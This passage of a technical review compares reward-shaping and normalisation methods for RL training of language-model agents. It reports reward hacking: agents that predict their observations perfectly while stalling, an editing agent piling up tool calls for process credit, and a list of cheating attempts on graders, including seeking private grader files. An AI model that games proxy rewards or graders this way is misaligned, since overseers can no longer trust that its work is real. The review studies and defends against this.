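| Clipping | Limits the score to between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Standardising | Subtracts μ and divides by s | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Min-max | Rescales the score by the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
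| Log-sigmoid | Applies log σ, centred on the 85th percentile | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Centred sigmoid | Applies σ, centred on reference answers | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | Trains separate scores for length and quality | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Regularisation | Adds a penalty when training the reward model | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |

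Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the scores. If the running mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the ceiling is 1. Once training has raised the mean to 10, the ceiling is about 11, and an answer that used to earn the maximum now falls below the lower limit. The reward at any one moment lies within a narrow band, but the band can rise without limit, so the policy can keep earning more by pushing its scores up. Standardising has a similar problem because it measures each score only relative to other recent scores.

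Min-max also depends on past scores, yet it did well. It maps each score to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest scores so far, a range that can only widen. If scores have ranged from −5 to 5, each extra point of score adds 0.1 to the reward. If the highest score later rises to 15, each point adds only 0.05. Extra points therefore add less reward as scores reach new extremes, but a single outlier can have the same effect. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that such outliers explain why min-max gave less consistent results than a sigmoid in their tests, since squeezing the ordinary scores together makes good and bad answers harder to tell apart.

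When Fu and colleagues extended training to two passes, the win rates of min-max and WARM fell, while the centred sigmoid's win rate stayed fairly high. Within its current range, min-max raises the reward by the same amount for each extra point of score, however high the score is.

The comparison changes both the shape of the reward curve and the relative strength of the KL penalty. With the listed KL weight of 0.005, squeezing the scores into a range of 1 also made the penalty stronger relative to the reward. In another test, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the raw score had the same two effects. Some of the centred sigmoid's advantage over the unshaped reward may therefore come from its smaller scale.

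Scale can't fully explain the results, because some curves with the same range did worse. An uncentred sigmoid had a much lower win rate. Fu and colleagues also tried σ(3(z − 3)), a steeper curve that rises only once an answer scores about 3 points above the reference. With that curve, training was slow at first and reward hacking appeared later.

Their check of the reward model's accuracy suggests why. The model's estimate of how often an answer beats the reference agreed with DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8, but became less accurate above that. At an estimate of 0.8, which corresponds to z = 1.39, an answer receives 80% of the maximum reward under the ordinary centred sigmoid but less than 1% under the shifted curve. The shifted curve therefore gives nearly all its reward in the range where the scores are least reliable.

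### Where the benefit shrinks

With B = 1 and β = 0.005, the bound e^(B/β) is e^200, or about 7 × 10^86, which is too large to affect the best policy in practice. The benefits that Fu and colleagues measured must come from something else, such as the lower value of further gains or the reward's effect on learning before the policy gets near the optimum.

Their main explanation is that bounded rewards help PPO's value function. Extreme rewards make its predictions less accurate, which distorts the advantages. They prove that, if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their γ of 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much about their runs. If we ignore the KL penalty, a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of an answer has a variance of at most 0.25, which is a much simpler and more informative bound.

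Results on a second dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge, partly support this explanation. Under PPO without shaping, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed. Neither model collapsed with the centred sigmoid. Under advantage actor-critic, a simpler method that also relies on a learned value function, Gemma2-2B ended with a win rate of about 40% without shaping and 74% with it. However, Llama 3.1 8B was stable under this method even without shaping.

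Under GRPO, which has no learned value function, the effect was smaller. Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 68% to 52% without shaping. With the centred sigmoid it still fell, but only to about 62%. GRPO also undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening when it divides by the standard deviation within each group. If three answers score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference, the sigmoid turns these scores into 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998. Their advantages are still −1.36, +0.36 and +1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and +1.22 for the raw scores.

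Qwen3-4B showed no clear benefit from shaping. Under PPO it improved gradually with or without shaping, and under GRPO it reached about 84% without shaping and 81% with it. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to the form of the reward, but they did not test this.

The large differences in the table also depend on when the methods are compared. Every method ran for the same length of time, and by the end the unshaped policy was long past its peak. Fu and colleagues report that the centred sigmoid did little to raise the win rate of a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage was that it kept the policy good for longer, which gave a designer more time to stop training. The training reward levelled off during this period, so a designer could use it to decide when to stop without repeated outside tests.

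Language models judged most of these results, but two of the researchers also compared 200 pairs of answers from the centred-sigmoid run of Gemma2-2B under PPO. One preferred the trained policy's answer in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about three quarters of the pairs.

None of these runs had a trusted terminal reward, and flattening the reward model's score can't correct a wrong ranking. In one example from unshaped training, a user asked how a Caribbean trip compared in price with one to Las Vegas. The policy described beaches, snorkelling and resorts at length but never compared the prices. If a reward model scores such an answer far above the reference, the centred sigmoid still gives it a reward close to 1.

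If a program can check the answer, a designer could anchor the sigmoid to a terminal reward by giving the sigmoid a weight below 1. Fu and colleagues tested only dialogue, which had no such check, and left reasoning tasks to future work.

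## How do normalisation and weights change the balance between components?

Training responds to differences between attempts, so a reward component's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its assigned weight. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use two rewards to train language models to call software tools. The format reward is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise, while the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 depending on how correct the calls are. Both have a weight of 1, but correctness can change the total six times as much as format can. *Decomposer* (2026), a project that converts music into programs, notes that high-variance components can dominate a sum of rewards even when the designer meant several components to matter.

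### Running averages and Pop-Art

Many PPO implementations divide rewards by a running standard deviation to keep the value function's targets at a similar scale. Dividing the total reward this way preserves the balance between its components, but dividing each component by its own standard deviation changes it.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. Its terminal reward then has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a success counts for 2 after scaling. If the shaping reward has a standard deviation of 0.05, each unit of it counts for 20. With a written λ of 0.5, a unit of shaping is worth 10, five times as much as a success, so the effective λ is 5. For a learned progress estimate, the guarantee that successes outrank failures required a λ below 1. At a success rate of 1%, the terminal reward's standard deviation is about 0.1, and the effective λ is about 1. If the spread of the shaping reward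 stays the same, shaping therefore gains influence as the agent improves during training, which is the opposite of what most designers want.

Subtracting a running mean from every step's reward can also change the task if the agent can influence when an attempt ends. A mean of 0.02 lowers the reward for each extra step by 0.02, which favours shorter attempts, while a mean of −0.02 raises it by 0.02 and favours longer ones.

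The method with which van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping in Atari, called Pop-Art, avoids these problems by rescaling what the value network has to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns. The network outputs a normalised number z, and its value estimate is σz + μ. When new data change the statistics to μ′ and σ′, the program also adjusts the weights w and bias b of the network's last layer:

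w′ = (σ/σ′)w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

Substituting these into σ′z′ + μ′ gives σz + μ again, so every value estimate stays the same and only the scale of future errors changes. GRPO has no value network to rescale, and it divides by a different standard deviation for each group of attempts.

### How λ cancels

In an all-fail group, every terminal reward is 0 and the score of attempt i is λΦᵢ. Its GRPO advantage is

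Aᵢ = λ(Φᵢ − mean of Φ) / (λ × standard deviation of Φ + ε)

Unless λ is so small that ε matters, it cancels.

Suppose seven of eight attempts end with a progress of 0.30 and one ends with 0.31. The mean is 0.30125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.00354, so the leading attempt gets an advantage of 0.00875/0.00354, or about 2.5. A single success among seven failures with no progress gets the same advantage. Ignoring ε, when one of n attempts scores higher than the others and the others are tied, its advantage is (n − 1)/√n, however small the difference. With an ε of 10⁻⁶, the leading attempt in the first group would lose half its advantage only if λ fell to about 0.0003.

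The same lead in progress matters far less in a group that contains a success. With λ = 0.25, six failures at 0.30, one at 0.31 and one success, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.42. The extra 0.01 of progress then raises a failed attempt's advantage by about 0.006. In the all-fail group, it raised the advantage by 2.8, more than 400 times as much. Every success still outscores every failure in its group, but that guarantee doesn't limit how strongly differences between failures affect training.

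Shaping also depends on this amplification to teach the model anything substantial from failed attempts. Ma and colleagues found differences in progress in 54.9% of all-fail groups when training a model with 4 billion parameters, and in 38.6% with 9 billion. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that progress becomes the whole objective in such groups, but argue that this is safe in their case because they measure progress exactly. Even with an exact measure, a lead of 0.01 may be luck, and it would still be amplified. The danger is greater when an agent can raise the measure without getting closer to finishing the task.

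### Agents that chose to be predictable

Wang (2026) studied a reward of this kind in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The agents were Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the main environment was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step, the model also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction's accuracy from 0 to 1. The shaping reward was 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step.

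The changes in potential add up to at most 0.1 over an attempt, while completing the task earned 10. The policy invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that this small reward is harmless, though, because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions and not just on the state of the environment.

On ALFWorld, every run collapsed when the prediction reward had a fixed weight and ordinary division by the group's standard deviation was used. Final success rates for the three model sizes were 0%, 0.7% and 0%, compared with 17.9%, 42.9% and 45.0% without the prediction reward. The two larger models improved at first, then declined. By the end, the agents predicted their observations perfectly but ran to the 50-step limit without completing anything. In a replay, the smallest collapsed agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 21%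 and 4.6 for a healthy agent.

Wang's software made the amplification stronger by normalising individual steps instead of whole attempts. Four attempts of up to 50 steps give a pool of up to 200 numbers, in which a single advantage can reach about 14, compared with 1.5 for four whole attempts. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in all-fail groups. As the agent became more predictable, it succeeded less often, which created more all-fail groups and strengthened the push towards predictability. Once its predictions were perfect, the prediction reward gave almost no training signal, but by then the agent no longer had any successes to learn from.

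Lowering λ didn't help. At λ = 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, the largest advantages were about 7.2, 9.1 and 7.3, and all three runs collapsed. This test alone doesn't prove that the prediction reward caused the collapses, because a small penalty for invalid actions went into the same pool and would also have been amplified. But the runs without a prediction reward had the same penalty and never collapsed.

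The table shows success rates for the model with 4 billion parameters over 140 games. Where there are several figures, each comes from a separate training run.

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Divide by the group's standard deviation | 42.9%, 40.7%, 48.6% |
| Yes | Divide by the group's standard deviation | 0.7%, 0.0% |
| Yes | The same, but discard all-fail groups | 40.7% |
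| Yes | Normalise the prediction reward separately | 27.9%, 32.1% |
| Yes | Subtract the mean only | 52.9% |
| No | Subtract the mean only | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still brought no measurable benefit. Most variants had only one run, and healthy repeats of the same method differed by up to 17 percentage points, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little. The contrast between collapse and no collapse is much more reliable, and it also held for other algorithms. PPO and two methods that don't divide by a within-group standard deviation did not collapse with the same prediction reward, but a GRPO variant that compares attempts step by step and keeps the division did.

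Wang also replaced the accuracy scores with random numbers of the same variance. Success measured during training fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for the matched run without a prediction reward, but the agent didn't collapse. Amplified noise was therefore harmful by itself, but complete collapse seems to have required a signal the agent could control.

All-fail groups aren't essential either. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, attempts earn a continuous score between 0 and 1, so strict all-fail groups do not form. With a small product catalogue, the prediction reward still reduced success from 60.0% to 0.5%, and removing the division brought it back to 57.5%. If task scores within a group are close together, a small shaping reward can supply most of the variation in total reward.

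### Centring and separate normalisation

The simplest fix is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Each advantage then keeps the scale of the original rewards, and λ has its intended effect. Another option is to normalise the terminal and shaping rewards separately, multiply each result by its weight, and add them. For all three methods, the table gives the advantage of the attempt that stands out in each of the two groups of eight from the earlier example.

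| Method | Progress 0.31 among 0.30s, λ = 0.25 | The same, λ = 0.025 | Lone success, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then divide by the standard deviation | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Normalise separately, then weight and add | 0.62 | 0.06 | 3.09 |
| Add, then subtract the mean only | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 1.09 |

Separate normalisation restores λ's effect, but it still scales trivial differences up to a fixed size. This may explain why it did poorly in Wang's experiment, even though its largest shaping advantages were only 0.066 to 0.077, compared with 0.098 in the healthy run that only subtracted the mean. With mean subtraction alone, the shaping advantages shrink as the agent's predictions become more alike, whereas separate normalisation keeps enlarging whatever differences remain.

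Liu and colleagues propose separate normalisation for a different reason, which is that ordinary GRPO can give the same advantage to attempts that earn different rewards. Suppose each of two attempts can earn two rewards, each worth 1, and the first attempt earns neither. Ordinary GRPO gives the second attempt an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both, while separate normalisation gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, proves more generally that adding the rewards before normalising makes different mixtures with the same total indistinguishable, while separate normalisation can tell them apart.

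In the tool-calling experiment, separate normalisation raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted output from 76.3% to 80.7%. These are averages over five runs. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gave an accuracy of 29.3%, but none of the output had the correct format. This is nearly the reverse of Wang's result. The format reward may have needed amplification. When all the attempts in a group have similar correctness scores, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges their differences in format. Without the division, these small differences can be outweighed by much larger differences in correctness in other groups. Amplifying a small reward can therefore help when it measures something the designer wants, but do damage when the agent can increase it at the expense of the task.

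After combining the separately normalised rewards, Liu and colleagues normalise again across the whole batch of tasks to keep the advantages at a stable size. This can undo part of the remedy. If every group in the batch fails, the terminal reward contributes nothing and every combined advantage is proportional to λ, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels λ again. On a very hard set of tasks, this could happen often early in training.

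### Credit for individual turns

A designer who gives each turn its own credit also has to decide which turns to compare. Ma and colleagues use two terms. The first compares whole attempts and divides by the group's standard deviation. The second takes the reward from each turn onwards and subtracts the mean over all turns in the group, without dividing.

In the alarm task, suppose a group has two attempts. Attempt A changes nothing over two turns, while attempt B fixes two of the three alarms and then wrongly declares the task complete. The whole-attempt term is −0.71 for A and +0.71 for B, whatever the shaping weight λ. At λ = 0.5, the turn term adds 0.19 to each of B's first two turns and 0.03 to the third, and subtracts 0.14 from the last. The last turn, in which B makes the false declaration, still gets a total advantage of about +0.57. At λ = 0.05, the turn adjustments would be a tenth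 as large. So λ controls how credit varies within an attempt but doesn't affect the larger whole-attempt term.

Hu and colleagues compare each turn only with turns at the same position in other attempts. Later turns usually have less progress left to earn, and this comparison accounts for that. But turn 40 may be the middle of one attempt and a last-minute correction in another, and some attempts never reach turn 40.

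Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, combine comparison by position with separate normalisation. If oᵢ is the outcome score of attempt i and rᵢₜ the process score of its turn t, the advantage is

Aᵢₜ = normalised oᵢ + λ × normalised rᵢₜ

The outcome score is normalised across the attempts at a task, and each process score is normalised across the turns at the same position. Normalisation can't cancel λ, because λ multiplies a score that is already normalised, but λ can still be too large.

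### When an editing agent kept looking at the footage

Zhao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on four kinds of film-trailer editing task: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. The model could view frames, analyse audio and run editing software for up to 100 turns. Training used 716 tasks from 43 films, and testing used 81 tasks from six other films, with four attempts each. A language model scored every turn as −1, 0 or +1, and the researchers averaged three such scores. The outcome score came from comparison with the released trailer, a different language-model judge, or both, depending on the task.

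They compared training on the outcome alone with two ways of adding the process score. One kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. The other kept it at 0.5 for the first 20 updates and then reduced it according to

λ = 0.5 × [1 − (update − 20)/10]³

This gives about 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and 0 from update 30 onwards.

| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed λ | Decaying λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
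| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | not compared here | 0.552 |
| Sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |

With a fixed λ, the process score kept rising after update 30 while the outcome score fell. The model looked at more footage and wrote more reasoning, but often reached a limit before submitting anything. The scoring rules may be one reason. A turn could earn +1 for finding relevant new information, while routine file operations and status updates earned 0. If one attempt was wrapping up at turn 40 while the others were still finding useful footage, its turn would score below average. The rules penalised repetition only in narrow cases, such as running the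 same command three turns in a row with the same result.

Reducing λ to zero more than made up for the loss in the overall score. Nearly all of the gain over outcome-only training came from the longest task, which was sound and transitions. The decaying version was slightly worse at choosing and trimming shots. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce λ after looking at the training curves of the fixed version, and they trained each version only once. The results therefore show that this schedule can work, but they give little guidance on when to start reducing λ in a new task.

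### Decay, gates and floors

Reducing λ gradually works only if λ affects the advantages. In the video-editing study, λ multiplied the process score after normalisation, so cutting λ to an eighth reduced the process advantages by the same factor. Wang applied λ before normalisation, so it cancelled out in groups where every attempt failed. A slow reduction to zero didn't prevent the collapse, which began when λ was still about 0.068. The agent did not recover during the last 30 or so updates, when λ was below 0.01. A faster reduction that finished while the agent was still improving avoided the collapse and ended with a success rate of 40.1%. Switching a collapsed agent to mean-only normalisation for 50 updates had no effect, because the agent no longer had any successes to learn from.

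After λ reaches zero, all-fail groups again provide no signal. A designer therefore has to keep the shaping reward long enough for the agent to start succeeding, but remove it before the agent learns to exploit it. An automatic rule based on the success rate might time the removal more reliably than a fixed update number.

A multiplicative gate avoids the timing problem by giving the extra reward only when the attempt succeeds. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to obtain, and a smaller model trained the same way maximised it within about 100 updates while its accuracy fell. For a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. The model clearly exceeded it more often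 only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

In the next experiment, only correct answers received the length reward. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. The length reward's weight also became more useful, because lowering it now steadily increased the share of answers over the limit.

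The gate removes the extra reward when every attempt in a group fails, but normalisation can still cancel the weight when every attempt succeeds. If seven correct answers are within the length limit and one is too long, ordinary GRPO gives the long one an advantage of about −2.5 at any length weight. This may be acceptable for easy problems, where a shorter correct answer is usually better, but it would be worse if the extra reward were an unreliable judgement of style.

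A constrained formulation treats the task reward as a floor. The designer picks a minimum success rate c, and training maximises the other reward among policies that reach it. In practice, the program maximises

shaping reward + μ × (success rate − c)

and adjusts the multiplier μ as training goes on. It raises μ while the success rate is below c and lowers it, to no less than zero, once the rate is above c. The designer chooses a success rate instead of guessing a weight. Constrained RLHF uses similar multipliers with several learned scores, and holds each score near a chosen level so that the policy stops gaining from pushing it higher.

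A floor suits cases where the second reward, such as brevity, is valuable in itself, but it fits less well when shaping is only a means to success. With c = 0.6, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time with a perfect shaping score beats one that succeeds 90% of the time with a slightly lower shaping score. If the agent can't yet reach the floor, μ keeps growing.

Group normalisation also keeps the shaping advantages at full size in an all-fail group, however large μ becomes, because μ multiplies terminal rewards that are all 0. The designer can instead normalise the two rewards separately, then weight the terminal reward by μ/(1 + μ) and the shaping reward by 1/(1 + μ). At μ = 9, the shaping weight is then 0.1 in every group. But μ is highest when the agent rarely succeeds, so this version suppresses shaping when the agent has the fewest successes to learn from.

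## Does checked partial progress help language-model agents learn?

Decay schedules, gates and floors are worth using only if the shaping reward helps the agent learn. The fairest test is a task where a program can check progress in the environment, because a poor result then can't be due to a bad estimate of progress.

### Credit for the turn that made the progress

Ma and colleagues trained agents on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. One test set had 168 tasks with apps the agents had seen in training, and a harder one had 417 tasks, including some with unfamiliar apps. The agents were Qwen3.5 language models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers ran each training method three times per model size, with 50 updates in each run. The table shows average success rates on the first test set, in per cent.

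| Training reward | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward only, GRPO | 66.32 | 72.79 | 75.00 |
| Terminal reward only, best of four methods | 67.46 | 76.96 | 78.45 |
| Final progress added to the score | 65.40 | 74.78 | 76.41 |
| The same, plus credit for each turn | 71.53 | 78.15 | 78.65 |
| The same, with turn credit discounted at γ = 0.95 | 68.48 | 68.20 | 65.13 |

Turn-level credit beat the best terminal-only method by 4.1 percentage points for the smallest model, 1.2 for the middle one and 0.2 for the largest. On the harder test set, the leads were 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points. The 4.1-point lead is uncertain because runs of the terminal-only method, a GRPO variant called DAPO, had a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The 5.2-point lead over plain GRPO is more reliable, since the standard deviations in that comparison were only 1.3 and 0.5. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger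 models gain less because they fail less often, so a progress signal adds less information.

Adding final progress to each attempt's score restores a signal to many all-fail groups, but it didn't reliably help by itself. Across three model sizes and two test sets, it scored higher than plain GRPO in four comparisons and lower in two, by no more than 2 points either way. The version with turn-level credit gives whole attempts the same scores, yet it did better in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. One likely reason is that whole-attempt credit reinforces everything in the best failed attempt, including a false claim that the task is complete.

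Besides crediting progress, though, the turn-level term counts the terminal reward a second time, which makes updates larger after a success. Another version, which helps separate the two effects, kept the extra terminal reward but spread each turn's progress reward across the words of that turn, so credit declined gradually within the turn instead of dropping at its end. For the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, success fell to 63.2%, below plain GRPO, so larger updates can't explain that model's gain. It is a little surprising that such a small change in timing lowered its success by 8 points, and the change made almost no difference for the largest model.

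Ma and colleagues also tested turn-level credit in ToolSandbox, a second simulation of tool use. Success rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points over GRPO, depending on model size. The test set had only 21 tasks, so the gain is smaller than the 4.8 points that one task is worth. The result agrees in direction with the AppWorld result but adds little further evidence. Scores on separate function-calling tests barely changed from those of the untrained models, so the AppWorld training didn't seem to damage that more general skill.

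Discounting had a larger effect than any of these choices. Setting γ to 0.95 in the turn-level term lowered scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points for the three model sizes, and left the two larger models below plain GRPO. The discounted agents learned to stop early. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter agent went from 31.2 turns per attempt to 24.1, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. It also lost 6.6 points on easy tasks. Discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded was less harmful. It lowered the two larger models' scores by between 4 and 5 points and did not lower the smallest model's.

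### Tasks built from a hidden correct answer

AppWorld already had reliable checks, but Hu and colleagues had to create their own because long computing tasks rarely come with a way to grade unfinished work. They built each task backwards from a complete, correct answer that the agent never sees.

For a data-cleaning task, a program generates the true customer, product and transaction records of an imaginary shop. It writes these records out as ordinary files and then damages the files in known ways, for example by duplicating rows or deleting values. The agent receives the damaged files and has to build a clean database. Because the program created both the true records and the damage, it can compare any half-finished database with the true one.

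The progress score is a weighted sum over the stages of the work. Each stage can earn no more credit than the weakest stage it depends on, so a correct table of monthly totals built on wrong transactions earns nothing. Otherwise, an agent could hack the score by writing plausible final tables without doing the underlying work. The finished collection has 1,170 tasks in seven areas, from software engineering to quantum computing.

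Every task must pass eight automatic checks before it enters training. One check runs 14 attempts at cheating, such as submitting an empty file, copying the input, hard-coding the answer to one version of the task, or looking for the grader's private files. Every attempt must earn zero from both the progress scorer and the final verifier. Another check breaks a correct answer in a specific place and confirms that the matching part of the reward drops. If two separately written solvers produce different output, the designers treat the task description as ambiguous and reject the task. The scorer, the verifier and the solvers share no code, so a bug in one doesn't automatically appear in the others.

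These checks are unusually thorough, but they cover only the ways of cheating that the designers thought of. A model in training makes hundreds of attempts per update and may find a way they missed.

### Paying for progress once or at every turn

To compare reward designs, Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 264 of their easier tasks. They tested it on 18 computing, mathematics and science tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, with five attempts per task. Each attempt gets a score between 0 and 1.

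| Training reward | GPU-hours per update | Mean score | Mean of each task's best score | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Terminal reward only | 16.7 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Current progress, paid at every turn | 9.7 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Change in progress, compared across all turns | 10.9 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Change in progress, compared by turn position | 9.0 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 |

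Training on the terminal reward alone did not change the mean score. All three progress rewards raised it slightly, and the full method had the best top scores. But the number of solved tasks differed by only one out of 18. A gain of 0.04 in the mean score is smaller than the gain from completing one more task, and every version used the same single random seed. The table supports the claim that some progress signal beats none on these tasks, but it provides little evidence about which kind is best.

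Rewarding current progress tied with the full method on mean score, but attempts were longer and more of them ran out of space before submitting anything. This version adds Φ itself to the reward at every turn, instead of the change in Φ. An agent with a nearly finished database therefore collects a high reward on every further turn until it submits, even if it does nothing useful.

The version also set γ to 0, so each turn got credit only for its own reward. Suppose an agent lists its files when its progress is already 0.9, and at the same point in another attempt, an agent builds a table that raises its progress from 0.2 to 0.4. The first turn gets 0.9 times the weight and the second only 0.4 times the weight, so training favours listing files. Rewarding changes in progress would give 0 and 0.2 times the weight instead. With γ at 0, earlier turns also get no credit for leading to a successful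 submission. Because both settings changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the extra length came from rewarding the same progress repeatedly and how much from the missing credit for later success.

Without the progress reward, the hidden answer made little difference to scores. Hu and colleagues also trained on tasks whose verifiers were written by a language model that had not seen the answer. That run scored 0.24, against 0.25 for terminal-only training with the hidden answer. The runs differed mainly in the compute they used. With the model-written verifiers, training discarded 88% of groups because every attempt in the group had earned the same reward, and each update took 22.3 GPU-hours.

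The same recipe helped larger models. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the share of attempts that fully solved the task rose from 12% to 16% on the 18 tasks, and from 4% to 10% on a selection from Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks take an expert about eight hours. For a 320-billion-parameter model, it rose from 29% to 37% on that selection, but the share of tasks the model could solve at least once in five attempts didn't change, so training seems to have made its existing abilities more reliable. These gains combine the effects of new tasks, more training and progress rewards, and Hu and colleagues compared the rewards separately only for the 9-billion-parameter model.

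### Checked steps in mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs can be checked even more strictly. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and each command in a proof is called a tactic. When a proof fails, Lean reports where the errors are. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turned these reports into rewards for individual tactics.

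Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics score −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 from the first error onwards, since later steps build on a broken argument. The program subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the usual whole-proof advantage, but only on the first word of each tactic, which determines the type of step. If a quarter of the proofs in a group succeed, this adds 0.75 for tactics in successful proofs, −0.30 for tactics before the first error in failed proofs, and −0.35 for tactics from that error onwards.

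Partial progress never gets a positive reward here. Adding sound but useless steps to a failed proof can't raise its reward, because each step gets a small penalty. The drawback is that when every proof in a group fails, training discourages every tactic, although it discourages those before the first error less strongly.

The table shows results for STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two collections of problems. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 32 or 64 attempts.

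| Training reward | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole proof only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Whole proof plus tactics | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| The same, with equal penalties for all tactics in failed proofs | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

Tactic rewards added a little more than a point on MiniF2F. On ProofNet, they helped with 32 attempts but made no difference with 64. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained 0.4 to 1.0 points over whole-proof training. STP-Lean did worse when trained with tactic rewards but no whole-proof reward, scoring 56.8% on MiniF2F and 17.9% on ProofNet at 64 attempts. That version's tactic reward also levelled off early in training.

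In the last row of the table, the penalties are equal, so the reward doesn't show which step failed. It only applies the result for the whole proof again at the start of each tactic. Most of the gain on MiniF2F remained, so it probably came from putting more weight on the choice of tactic rather than from knowing where the error was. Knowing where the error was seems to have helped on ProofNet, but the differences there are about a point. A large effect would have been surprising, since the two penalties differ by only 0.05 even when they are unequal.

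### Subgoals that a language model judges

Websites seldom provide checks for half-finished work, so Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check progress in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Gemini 2.5 Pro divides each web task into subgoals and judges whether the agent has reached them. For a task such as copying a software project, a subgoal might be to click the right button. A second model learns a smooth progress score from successful attempts, and the change in that score becomes the shaping reward.

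The approach targets a failure in which agents get stuck partway through a task and repeat themselves. This accounted for 42% to 49% of failures in an analysis of several untrained and partly trained agents. The new training method raised a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, from 6.4% to 43.0%. WebRL, an earlier system for training open models, had reached 38.4%. The comparison with WebRL is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate what the subgoals contributed.

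Completing the subgoals was an informative but far from exact sign of success. Of the attempts that reached every subgoal, 21% still failed the task, and 40% of successful attempts had skipped at least one. The share of subgoals completed was more useful for ranking attempts. When one successful and one failed attempt were picked at random, the successful one had completed the larger share about 84% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured this on attempts by an agent they had already trained with the method. This is reassuring because a proxy that tracks success well before training can track it badly afterwards.

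Unlike progress in the AppWorld experiments, this score can reach its maximum in a failed attempt and fall short of it in a successful one, so the ranking guarantee for exact checks doesn't apply. The training labels also rise smoothly between subgoals. If an agent finishes its second of three subgoals at step 4 and ends the task at step 9, step 7 gets a label of about 0.87 regardless of what the agent did there. The training examples are all successes, so they provide no direct evidence of how to score a failure that looks promising.

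### When easier tests replace the full one

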